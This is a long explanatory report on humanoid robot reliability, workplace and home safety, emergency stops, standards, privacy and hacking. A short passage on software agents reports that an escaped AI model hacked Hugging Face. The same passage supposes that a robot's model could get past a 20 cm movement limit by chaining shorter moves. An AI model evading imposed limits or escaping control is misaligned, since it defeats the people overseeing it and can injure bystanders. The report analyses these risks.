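Even with a 99.8% success rate, the robot would complete only about 37% of shifts without a failure. It would need a rate of about 99.98% to complete nine shifts in ten without one.

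The calculation treats every task as equally difficult, so it understates how reliable a robot that does only one job can be. An average of 74.8% may combine tasks the robot almost always completes with others it almost never does. Astra put the block in the bowl every time but, without an example, never picked up the mango. A factory can give the robot only the easy tasks, while a family will probably ask it to do whatever needs doing.

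Retrying failed steps also helps. If a robot detected every failure and retried each failed step once, its success rate per step would rise from 74.8% to 93.6%, and its chance of completing five steps would rise from 23% to 72%. But AI models often misjudge whether an attempt has worked. Li and colleagues report that on FailBench, a test of this ability, the best of 13 detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). If a robot caught 77% of its failures and retried those once, it would complete five steps 57% of the time. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be fixed by retrying.

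False alarms are a bigger nuisance when the robot rarely fails. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of the 480 tasks in a shift, and a failure detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. On average, the detector would miss about one of the five failures and raise about 109 false alarms. A simple sensor that confirms a part is in place would do better, and a factory that repeats the same job all day can afford to install one.

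Proving reliability takes many more trials than most researchers have run. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.8% of the time, a tester would need to see it complete about 1,440 tasks, or three full shifts, without failing. Astra's 19 successes with a block and a bowl are far too few to show that level of reliability.

### What can each workplace tolerate?

A data center can tolerate many failed repairs if the robot causes no new faults. If a robot tried to repair 100 failed network links and fixed 75, technicians would have only 25 left to repair. How often the robot causes a new fault matters more. Disturbing a neighbouring cable in two of those 100 attempts might be acceptable in an ordinary server hall but not in an AI cluster, which has few spare links. None of the RoboLab scores measures this kind of damage.

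A factory can tolerate few failures because parts keep arriving, but its engineers know the job in advance and can refine the program until it works. Among specialised systems, AgiBot reported a 99.99% success rate at loading and sorting tablets, and even Xiaomi's 98% at loading nuts is far above Astra's average on RoboLab.

A household might give a robot 30 tasks a day. At 99.8%, it would then fail about once every 16 days, which sounds tolerable if the failure is a badly folded shirt. The number of harmful failures in a year is

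N × (1 − p) × h

where N is the number of tasks, p is the success rate and h is the share of failures that injure someone or break something valuable. With 10,950 tasks a year and one harmful failure in every 100, a household would have one about every four and a half years. A million households would have roughly 230,000 a year. Homes therefore need either a much higher success rate than factories or robots whose failures are nearly always harmless, and the second may be easier to achieve with a light, slow machine.

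### How does a harmless instruction go wrong?

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the real robot knocked over the shelf when asked to swap the positions of fruit and vegetables. In simulation, it knocked over a vase while moving a mango toward its target. In another simulated task, it correctly opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, but the open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl. The instructions were harmless and Astra had interpreted them correctly, but it had planned the next movement without accounting for what else that movement would affect.

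The harness can also make the robot move unsafely. Wang and colleagues found that their motion-planning software occasionally produced a wild path, and the arm swept across the table before Astra received another image. Limiting each movement to 0.8 seconds reduced the damage such a path could do, but it doesn't make the robot safe around people, because someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time. Zhou and colleagues' controller rejected movements that the joints couldn't make, but it couldn't guarantee that a permitted movement wouldn't hit something.

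Success scores can miss this damage. If a simulator checks only where the mango ends up, a robot that breaks the vase on the way can still get full marks. So Wang and colleagues also reviewed videos of the attempts and counted dropped objects and unwanted contact. Customers should ask OpenAI for the same counts from its humanoid.

### Would a robot refuse a dangerous instruction?

Safety tests for chatbots mostly check for harmful words in a request. But a robot can receive a harmless-sounding request that is dangerous to carry out, such as moving a pan while a child is reaching for it. To recognise the danger, the model must combine the instruction with the camera image and predict what the movement will do. Astra struggled with this kind of prediction in the cases of the vase and the shelf, so there is little reason to assume that its safe behaviour in text will carry over.

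Li and colleagues treat safety separately from task success and list several projects that study it, including SafeVLA-Bench. A useful test has to pair dangerous situations with similar-looking harmless ones and report the results for each. Otherwise a robot that refused every instruction would get a perfect score.

If a household gave its robot about 30 instructions a day and one in 5,000 was dangerous, the robot would receive about two dangerous instructions a year. A model that caught 95% of these and wrongly refused 1% of harmless instructions would block about two dangerous actions a year and 109 harmless ones. The owner would soon get used to overriding it. To wrongly refuse only about one instruction a month, the model would have to limit its false refusals to about one in 900 harmless instructions. The problem is easier in factories, where engineers can approve a short list of tasks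 and block everything else.

People can also deliberately manipulate the models that control robots, so the model shouldn't be the only thing that prevents a dangerous movement.

### What do OpenAI's software agents suggest?

A robot run by a general-purpose model might also do something nobody asked for. OpenAI has already had a serious case of this in software, when an escaped model hacked Hugging Face. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, includes tests of whether Astra respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, and whether it deceives users when a search tool is broken. The headings of its alignment chapter cover software work, and none mentions robots.

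Respecting restrictions probably matters just as much in a robot. Zhou and colleagues' controller limited each command to a movement of 20 cm. A model that treated such a limit as an obstacle could get past it with several shorter movements, each permitted. Trying too hard to finish an ordinary task could lead it to do this, even if nobody had given it a harmful goal.

The comparison has limits. One incident shows that something can happen but not how often. The model that hacked Hugging Face worked in computer systems, where an agent can act in many places within seconds, while a robot is in one place and people nearby can see it. A robot's model also doesn't need the same tools. Astra could still control the arm after Wang and colleagues switched off Codex's web search and command-line access. A company that left those tools on would add the risks of a software agent to those of a robot.

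A robot's physical mistakes are harder to reverse than software errors because they can permanently injure people. The emergency stop should therefore act directly on the motors, without going through the model. This is straightforward for a robot arm on a bench, but a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut.

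## How are workers kept safe around a humanoid?

Factories mostly protect workers from humanoids by keeping the two apart, and employers have few other proven options. Agility's Digits worked behind barriers until the company redesigned the robots. No published safety standard fully covers robots that have to balance, and nobody has established how hard a humanoid can safely bump into a person.

Most humanoids are about as big as a small adult. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering body IEEE, gives an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Nearly all the models surveyed have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

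### How a humanoid can hurt someone

The simplest accident is a blow from a moving arm. The arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v is the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. An arm with 5 kg of moving mass has 10 joules of energy at 2 metres a second. Heavy gearing stiffens the joints, which makes the blow worse.

Crushing can be dangerous even at low speed, because a person pinned against a rack cannot move away while the motors keep pushing. A robot strong enough to hold a 25 kg server at arm's length can push with a force equal to the server's weight, about 245 newtons. Fingers can also get caught in the robot's elbow or knee as it bends.

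The robot may drop what it is carrying. A 25 kg server that falls from 1.5 metres lands with about 370 joules of energy. The toecap of a European safety boot has to withstand an impact of 200 joules, which the same server exceeds if it falls more than 82 cm.

The robot itself can fall too. The energy it releases is

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height through which its centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, this is 60 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 530 joules. The true figure is a little lower because the trunk has some thickness, so the centre of mass stops above the floor.

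If a robot 1.63 m tall toppled like a rigid pole pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. From a five-degree lean, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds. Someone watching the robot might have time to step aside, but a technician kneeling beside it with a cable might not.

Batteries add a danger that remains after the robot stops moving. If a fall, a fault or overcharging damages a lithium-ion cell, the cell can heat itself until it burns and sets off the cells next to it. A 2 kWh battery stores 7.2 million joules, and an emergency stop cannot halt the chemical reaction. No public figures show how often humanoid batteries catch fire. Figure AI wanted to destroy its old robots by having them jump into molten steel, but no foundry it contacted in the United States or Mexico would accept robots with lithium-ion batteries, according to its *F.02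 Decommission* (2026).

### Why an emergency stop can make things worse

When someone presses the emergency stop on a fixed arm, brakes lock the joints and the power goes off. The arm stays where it is because its base is bolted down. A two-legged robot isn't bolted down, and Prather and Keller point out that engineers have to assume it will fall over even if every joint is locked. A worker who presses the button because the robot is too close could make it fall on someone.

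Prather and Keller suggest grading robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power to everything immediately |
| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb the energy of its movement |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space and cover its dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position; at Level 3-1, it keeps enough power in its joints to do this even if the main supply fails |
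| 4 | Always works in a way that would keep a collapse from endangering anyone nearby |

The higher levels protect people better if everything works. But at Level 3 the robot needs its cameras, software and motors to reach a safe state, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the button. Level 4 avoids that dependence but restricts how the robot can work. For example, the robot could not lean over a workbench with a person on the other side.

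IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, allows an emergency stop to bring a machine to rest under control before cutting the power. A humanoid could kneel before its power is cut. A simple timer, separate from the AI model, could cut the power after a second or two even if the robot had not finished kneeling. If the software had failed, the robot might still fall, but it could not keep moving under its own power.

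### Fences and safe distances

A fence is the oldest safeguard and still the easiest to check. Opening its gate trips a switch that stops the robot. Where parts pass through the fence, a light curtain (a row of light beams) detects anyone who reaches in. A fence around a humanoid also has to withstand a 60 kg robot falling against it.

Without a fence, the robot has to detect people and stop before it reaches them. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The formula for the protective separation distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people:

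S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D_s + C + Z_h + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Protective separation distance | To be found |
| v_h | Speed of the person toward the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| T_r | Time the system takes to detect the person and start stopping | 0.1 s |
| T_s | Time the robot then takes to stop | 0.5 s |
| v_r | Speed of the robot toward the person | 1 m/s |
| D_s | Distance the robot covers while stopping | 0.25 m |
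| C | Allowance for a hand or arm that gets past the sensors before they detect it | Left out at first |
| Z_h | Possible error in the measured position of the person | Left out at first |
| Z_r | Possible error in the measured position of the robot | Left out at first |

The person keeps walking for the full 0.6 seconds and covers 0.96 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before it starts to slow down. At constant deceleration, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed, so it covers another 0.25 m. Together they cover 1.31 m.

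Allowances of 0.85 m for an outstretched arm and 0.1 m for each position error increase the distance from 1.31 m to about 2.4 m. At half the speed and with the same braking, the robot stops in half the time, and the basic distance before allowances falls to 0.67 m.

The formula assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, but one that can topple is still dangerous. Prather and Keller describe one possible remedy, though they don't propose it as a rule. The robot would treat the area within its own height as a danger zone and extend the zone in the direction of travel. If someone came close, it would put both feet on the ground and stand almost still, positioned so that it would fall away from the person. Adding a robot height of 1.63 m to the previous result gives a distance of about 4 m.

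Few workplaces have that much room. An aisle between server racks is often little more than a metre wide, so a robot working in one would have to stop when a technician entered and wait until one of them left. On a factory floor, a person walking straight past at 1.6 m/s would be within 4 m of the robot for about five seconds. If that happened once a minute, the robot would lose around 8% of its working time, and it could not run at all while someone worked at the next bench.

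### How hard can a robot touch someone?

The alternative is to allow contact but keep it gentle. Many small factory arms, called collaborative robots, work this way. ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, based on when pressure begins to hurt. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a lasting squeeze and 280 for a brief bump. Lifting a server takes 245 newtons, well above the limit for a squeeze, so a robot strong enough to lift one has to limit its force in software whenever a person is within reach.

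The same specification treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness, k, of 25 newtons per millimetre. A brief bump can transfer up to F²/2k, or about 1.6 joules, without exceeding the force limit, F. A falling 60 kg robot releases more than 300 times as much energy.

A humanoid could exceed the limit just by walking into someone. In this model, the chest has an effective mass of 40 kg. An arm with 5 kg of moving mass could hit it at about 0.84 m/s without exceeding the limit, but a rigid 60 kg robot could walk into it at only about 0.36 m/s, less than a quarter of normal walking speed. Padding and flexible joints would raise the permitted speed.

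These numbers give only a rough idea of scale. Prather and Keller stress that the limits apply to single arms on stable bases and that nobody knows the right limits for humanoids, which can touch a person in several places at once. The limits are also meant for people who deliberately work with a robot, so an accidental collision with someone walking past needs its own risk assessment.

### Which rules apply in December 2026?

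| Rule | Status | What it means for a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Revised in 2025 | Covers industrial robots on fixed or stable bases |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Will cover balancing robots in industrial workplaces |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | In force | Requires employers to deal with serious known hazards, but has no rules specific to robots |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Requires makers to show that their machines are safe before selling them |

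ISO 10218 covers hazards such as unexpected starts, excessive speed and faulty controls, and its 2025 revision incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066. Humanoid makers can borrow from the standard, but Prather and Keller warn against choosing requirements "à la carte", since each one may depend on the robot having a stable base.

ISO 25785-1, the standard meant for humanoids, is still being drafted. ISO, the international standards body, was consulting on a committee draft in mid-2026, and at least one more round of consultation normally follows. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025. The three-year timetable points to publication around the middle of 2028. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

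The draft covers robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs or wheels they have. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person always steers remotely. A planned second part will cover how customers install and use the robots. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that do not have to balance.

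In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law but has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those requiring employers to guard dangerous machines and disconnect power before repairs. The law's general duty clause also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Industry standards are voluntary, but OSHA can use them as evidence that a hazard was recognised. These duties fall on the employer, not the robot's manufacturer, so OpenAI would be responsible for its own staff, and a factory that bought its robot would be responsible for the workers there.

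Prather and Keller found that one voluntary US standard, R15.08-1, is broad enough to include legged robots. But the only cause of instability it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base, so it offers no useful guidance on robots that trip.

European law puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), machines sold before 20 January 2027 must follow the older Machinery Directive, while later ones must follow the new regulation. OpenAI's humanoid will almost certainly fall under the new regulation if the company sells it in Europe. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, where the Assembly has been considering the latest changes.

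Those changes, which took effect on 27 July 2026, concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), makers of machines with such AI will no longer have to separately meet the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The start date has not moved, although machine makers asked, in CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions.

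If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised European standard, regulators presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No such standard exists for balancing robots, so their manufacturers have to prove compliance themselves, which is harder. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that in the meantime manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Agility's claim that its new Digit can work safely beside people therefore depends mainly on the company's own evidence.

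### What the standards still cannot measure

In September 2025, an IEEE study group reported that it had found no published standard tests written specifically for humanoids (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). It also found that engineers have no common definition of stability, which can mean that a control system settles down, that a robot does no harm, or that it does not fall over.

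Proposed safety tests for humanoids include pushing a standing robot to measure how far it sways, making it walk over uneven ground, giving it heavier and less balanced loads, and knocking it over to measure the impact. These tests would let a customer compare robots. But there are far too many combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance to test them all, and nobody has shown that a robot that passes will also stay upright at work.

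Robot engineers usually rate a safety function by how often it fails dangerously. The most important functions on industrial robots are usually required to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This measure suits a switch or a brake, which either works or is broken, but a humanoid can fall even when all its parts are working, for example if it steps on a loose cable.

If the same target applied to falls, a robot that takes 2,000 steps an hour could fall only once in two billion steps. The target could be less strict where people are rarely nearby. Prather and Keller recommend learning from the engineers of self-driving cars, who also study situations in which the system does the wrong thing even though no component has failed.

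The human shape creates another risk that these tests would miss. People tend to expect a machine that looks human to understand more than it does. A worker might assume that a robot facing them has noticed them, or will let go of a box when they pull on it. Training can correct these assumptions, but people who haven't been trained may still make them.

### Injuries so far

Larry Layne, a US government researcher, found 41 work-related deaths involving robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Most of the robots were fixed in place. That is fewer than two deaths a year, but the pattern matters for humanoids because a fence doesn't protect workers who have to go inside it to service the robot.

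Humanoids currently need a lot of help. The robot in the earlier cost example would have a person close to it for up to 400 hours a year, so reducing interventions makes a robot safer as well as cheaper. People can give some help remotely, but they can't free a jammed part that way if the robot's own hand jammed it.

There is no public count of injuries from humanoids, and most known incidents come from testing. In a video that spread widely in May 2025, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree hangs from a small crane and suddenly thrashes its arms and legs while two men stand nearby. The robot may have thrashed because its balancing software was correcting for a fall while its feet were off the ground. At Longcheer's factory, faulty sensor readings made AgiBot's wheeled robots collide.

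The operating record is also too short to show that humanoids are safe. Even if nobody was hurt in Digit's 65,000 reported hours, the true injury rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as 3/65,000 per hour, or about nine per 100 full-time working years. Private US employers recorded 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023. Digit also spent most of its hours behind barriers, so those hours would be weak evidence of how safe it is to work beside the robot.

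### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious public allegations about humanoid safety come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him because he warned that its robots were dangerous.

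Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* details the complaint's main claims. In impact tests, the Figure 02 allegedly produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 0.64 cm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another robot reportedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

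Gruendel also faults Figure's management. He says employees stood near the robots without barriers, proper training or a reliable emergency stop, and that Figure dropped plans to certify the stop. The company allegedly removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. He also claims that Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it after they invested.

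Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says Figure told him the reason was a change in business direction, only weeks after giving him a raise and a favourable review. Documents confirming this would weaken Figure's explanation. But in June 2025, about two months before he lost his job, Gruendel publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery. Figure's lawyers will probably use the post, though it does not disprove his concerns about the rest of the robot.

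Gruendel wants compensation and a jury trial, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). No ruling, settlement or trial date had been reported by early December 2026, and *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock that Modern Robotics & A.I. published on 6 December, still covers the lawsuit. The claims remain untested, but several should be easy to check because impact tests produce measurements and certification work produces records. New tests would be harder to arrange, since Figure retired the Figure 02 in September 2026 and sent some of the robots into molten steel. A verdict would also be weak evidence about its successor, the Figure 03.

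Even so, the complaint draws attention to the developers' own employees, who are the most exposed to new humanoids because they work beside prototypes with unfinished safety systems. OpenAI will therefore first have to address workplace safety in its own laboratories, well before a robot reaches a customer.

### What does a restricted workplace solve?

An employer that controls the site can take safety measures that a robot maker cannot. It can keep visitors out, train everyone who enters, mark the robot's routes and keep cables off the floor. It can put sensors on the ceiling to detect a person approaching from behind a rack, where the robot's own cameras cannot see. It can also schedule robots and people to use the same area at different times. These measures suit a server hall well, because it needs few people and already has locked doors.

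These measures work best when the robot and the worker have separate jobs. They help much less when the two have to work together, such as to lift a server, because they can't do that from metres apart. They also do little to protect a technician who has to approach a robot that has stopped in an awkward position and may fall.

Workers are even harder to protect in construction, the data-center work Altman has mostly talked about. Several companies may share a site, and new workers who have never heard of the robot may arrive on any day. Fences would have to move with the work. Pile-driving machines work away from people, but a humanoid that hands tools to an electrician has to stand within arm's reach.

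A wheeled base would remove much of the difficulty on flat floors, because an ordinary emergency stop works on it and manufacturers can use more of the existing standards. The robot could still hit or crush someone, or tip over with a heavy load, but engineers know how to test for those risks. OpenAI has a good reason to use wheels instead of legs if it wants its robots to work near people before the standard for balancing robots is ready.

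## What changes when a humanoid enters a home?

Most measures that protect factory workers from humanoids depend on an employer who controls the building. A family cannot fence off its kitchen or train every guest, so a home robot has to be useful and safe in a place that nobody has prepared for it. There is no OpenAI robot to examine, so the best evidence comes from 1X and Figure.

### How a home differs from a factory

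| | Factory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Rarely changes | Changes every day |
| Floors | Flat and mostly clear | Stairs, rugs, toys and wet patches |
| Objects | A few known parts, mostly rigid | Thousands of items, many soft or fragile |
| People | Working adults with training | Also children, frail people, guests and pets |
| Supervision | Trained staff on site | An owner who may be asleep or out |
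| Separation | Fences, marked routes and sensors | Usually none |
| Time near people | Working shifts | Potentially all day |

A home's changing layout is mainly a problem for the robot's AI. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which introduced a robot model for household chores, describes doing even a simple task in a new setting as the biggest challenge in robotics.

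Fragile objects leave little room between dropping something and breaking it. To lift an object between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

mg/2μ

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. A 400 g glass needs about 3 newtons per finger if μ is 0.6, but about 10 if washing-up water lowers μ to 0.2. A robot that can't feel the glass slipping has to guess. 1X has given its home humanoid, NEO, hands with touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argues that good hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Towels rarely break, but they have no fixed shape for a camera to recognise.

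The best reason to give a home robot legs is so it can climb stairs, but stairs are also one of the worst places for it to fall. An owner could avoid that risk by keeping the robot on one floor, but would lose much of the benefit of legs.

The people and pets in a home are harder to plan for than workers in a factory. The contact limits for factory robots come from tests on healthy adults, and they give no permitted value for a sudden blow to the head. A toddler's head is at about the height of an adult-sized robot's hands. A cat may lie down where the robot is about to step, and a frail person who stumbles may grab the robot and pull it over. A robot switched on for a family's 16 waking hours a day could be near people for up to 5,840 hours a year, almost three times the hours a full-time employee works.

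In the earlier example, the safe distance between a robot and a worker was about 2.4 metres, which few kitchens allow. 1X has therefore tried to make contact less dangerous. NEO is 168 cm tall but weighs only 30 kg, about half as much as its competitors, and has a soft polymer body and motors that move its joints by pulling cables, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The low weight roughly halves the energy of a fall but doesn't make a pan of hot water any safer.

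### Who does NEO's work?

NEO costs $20,000 to buy, or $499 a month to rent with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Rent would add up to the purchase price after about 40 months.

1X says in *NEO Factory* (2026) that customers ordered 10,000 robots within five days of the October 2025 launch. But an order requires only a refundable $200 deposit, so 10,000 orders represent $2 million in deposits, compared with $200 million in sales if every customer bought a robot.

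Deliveries have been slow to start. In April 2026, 1X said that some customers would get their robots that year and others later, and that its own employees would get theirs first so they could test NEO at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned the first private deliveries by the end of the year. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) found the company still taking pre-orders in early October. American buyers come first, while subscribers must wait longer and other countries until at least 2027. 1X says it can build up to 10,000 robots a year at first, but this doesn't show how many are working in customers' homes.

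The Robot Report says NEO should be able to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. The company calls these operators "Experts". Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that they are based in the United States and would do most tasks at launch, though 1X has not given a percentage.

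In the best-known independent test, a human operator controlled everything NEO did. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot in 2025 and watched it load a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold a sweater and fetch water from a fridge. Even under human control, it was slow and made mistakes, and it took about five minutes to load three items into the dishwasher. Компьютерра also relays an account of a test by the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in which NEO lost its balance and could not pick something up from the floor.

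These tests show that NEO's body can do simple chores, slowly, when a person makes the decisions. They are weaker evidence about its current software. In January 2026, 1X announced an AI model that it said would let NEO act "across countless scenarios", but the announcement included no success rate that a buyer could compare with Stern's experience.

Operators also cost money. If each one costs 1X $25 an hour, which is only an assumption, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 20 hours, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. A company can afford that for a few early customers whose homes supply training data. With thousands of customers, it would need the robots to do most of the work themselves.

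### How well do robots do chores in unfamiliar homes?

Figure has released the most substantial results for a humanoid. Adcock (2026) announced on X in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots finished the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. They had learned these tasks elsewhere and did no training in the 30 homes.

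That is a real advance. Salvador reports that the success rate was only 9% when Figure left its dataset of human behaviour out of the model's early training and kept everything else the same. But the robot is still far from dependable, because if it had 30 such chores a day, it would fail at about 13 of them.

If the 420 trials are treated as a random sample, the true success rate is between about 52% and 61%. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because the trials took place in only 30 homes, and a robot that struggles with one bed will probably struggle with it again. Nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A rented home is also likely to have less clutter than a family's, and no children playing on the floor.

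Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence for all kinds of robot in February 2026, before Figure's trials, and rated six household tasks:

| Task | Rating | Best results | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with a full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Beds made and clothes put away in new homes | Reliable success at the first attempt |
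| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Separate robots loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces | One robot that could do the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Robots carried bags and put them in outdoor bins | Taking the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits | A robot watered plants but spilled water on leaves and the floor | Evidence from new plants or homes |
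| Cook simple meals | Early research | Sandwiches, omelettes and grilled meat | Complete recipes and learning new ones |

The results for laundry and bedrooms came from Physical Intelligence's robot arms, not humanoids. Folding is also only part of doing the laundry. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) notes that a person also empties pockets, treats stains, sorts, washes, dries and puts everything away. He wrote that he had yet to see a humanoid do any household chore from start to finish.

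Robots are far more reliable at work that resembles a factory's. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. It handled the same simple item each time, whereas a household laundry basket might contain one napkin and 30 other things.

Most household robots are two to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that this matters little if the owner can leave the robot to work alone. But an owner who goes out can't press the emergency stop or rescue a pet in danger. The argument therefore depends on the robot being safe enough to leave unsupervised, which is a much higher standard than being able to fold a shirt.

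Adcock hopes to have a robot that can do several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, though he has not promised it. He says Figure would offer the robot to consumers only after proving it safe and reliable, and that customers would probably lease it.

### What can the robot record, and who can watch?

A humanoid can see more of a home than a fixed security camera because it can walk through every room and open the cupboards. NEO has two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras that can take 90 pictures a second, and microphones that can detect where a sound comes from. It also remembers details of its surroundings so that it can offer more personal help, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*.

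A robot can use images without storing or sending them. 1X says NEO can run its AI on its onboard computer without relying heavily on the cloud. But a teleoperator needs live images of the home to steer the robot.

1X says an operator can connect only with the owner's permission and at a time the owner has booked, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during the session. Owners can have the software blur people and can mark rooms as no-go zones. These protections are sensible but leave gaps. Blurring people does not hide a bank statement or a box of medicine, or disguise voices. A robot that never enters the bedroom may still be able to see through an open door. Guests who don't know what the light means may not realize that an operator is connected.

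The sessions also provide training data for the robot's AI. 1X chief executive Bernt Børnich has said that buyers of the first robots must accept that an employee will see them and their homes, because the company cannot improve the product without their data, Компьютерра reports. But AI News' *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches* reports that customers can opt out of sharing data and keep the functions that run on the robot. The two reports are consistent if customers who opt out lose the operators' help, but their $20,000 robot would then mostly open doors and fetch things.

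A buyer should also ask how long the company keeps recordings, whether contractors can see them, and what happens to them if the buyer later withdraws consent. Even after the company deletes a video, the video's influence is hard to remove from a model already trained on it.

Private images taken by home robots have already leaked. In 2022 MIT Technology Review found that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up on social media. Contract workers who labelled the images to train AI had shared them. iRobot said the people in the test homes had agreed to be recorded, but they had presumably not agreed to have the images shared online.

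Guests and children usually have not agreed to let the robot record them. European data protection law gives them rights against a company that collects their images, regardless of what the owner has signed. In California, where 1X makes NEO, the law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before someone records it. An owner's consent in an app may not cover a visiting friend or a cleaner.

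### What if someone breaks into the robot's software?

The best-documented security weaknesses in humanoids involve Unitree, which sells some of the cheapest models. In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several of its two-legged and four-legged robots. The flaw could have let someone within wireless range take full control of a robot, which could then have spread the attack to others nearby. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

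Researchers at the security company Alias Robotics found that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent information about its condition and sensors to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its user. The manufacturer designed the robot to do this, so no intruder was needed.

These findings show that robots already on sale can have such flaws, though not that NEO has them or that a future OpenAI robot would. A hacked camera can spy on a family, but a hacked humanoid could also unlock the front door or knock someone down. A home robot therefore needs some protections that don't depend on software, such as motors too weak to cause serious injury and a switch that physically disconnects the microphones.

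The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. This matters for a $20,000 robot, which could still work long after its maker stops updating it.

### Which safety rules apply in a home?

The main international standard is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry for people. Manufacturers who follow it assess hazards such as harmful contact, instability, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot. ISO has drafted a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally, in homes and commercial buildings. ISO's draft standard for balancing robots covers only restricted workplaces, so it does not apply to a two-legged robot in a home.

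American regulators mostly act after a product goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve household robots in advance and has no mandatory standard specific to them. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Manufacturers can test their robots against UL 3300, a voluntary standard for service and entertainment robots. OSHA, the workplace regulator, generally has no role when a family uses its own robot.

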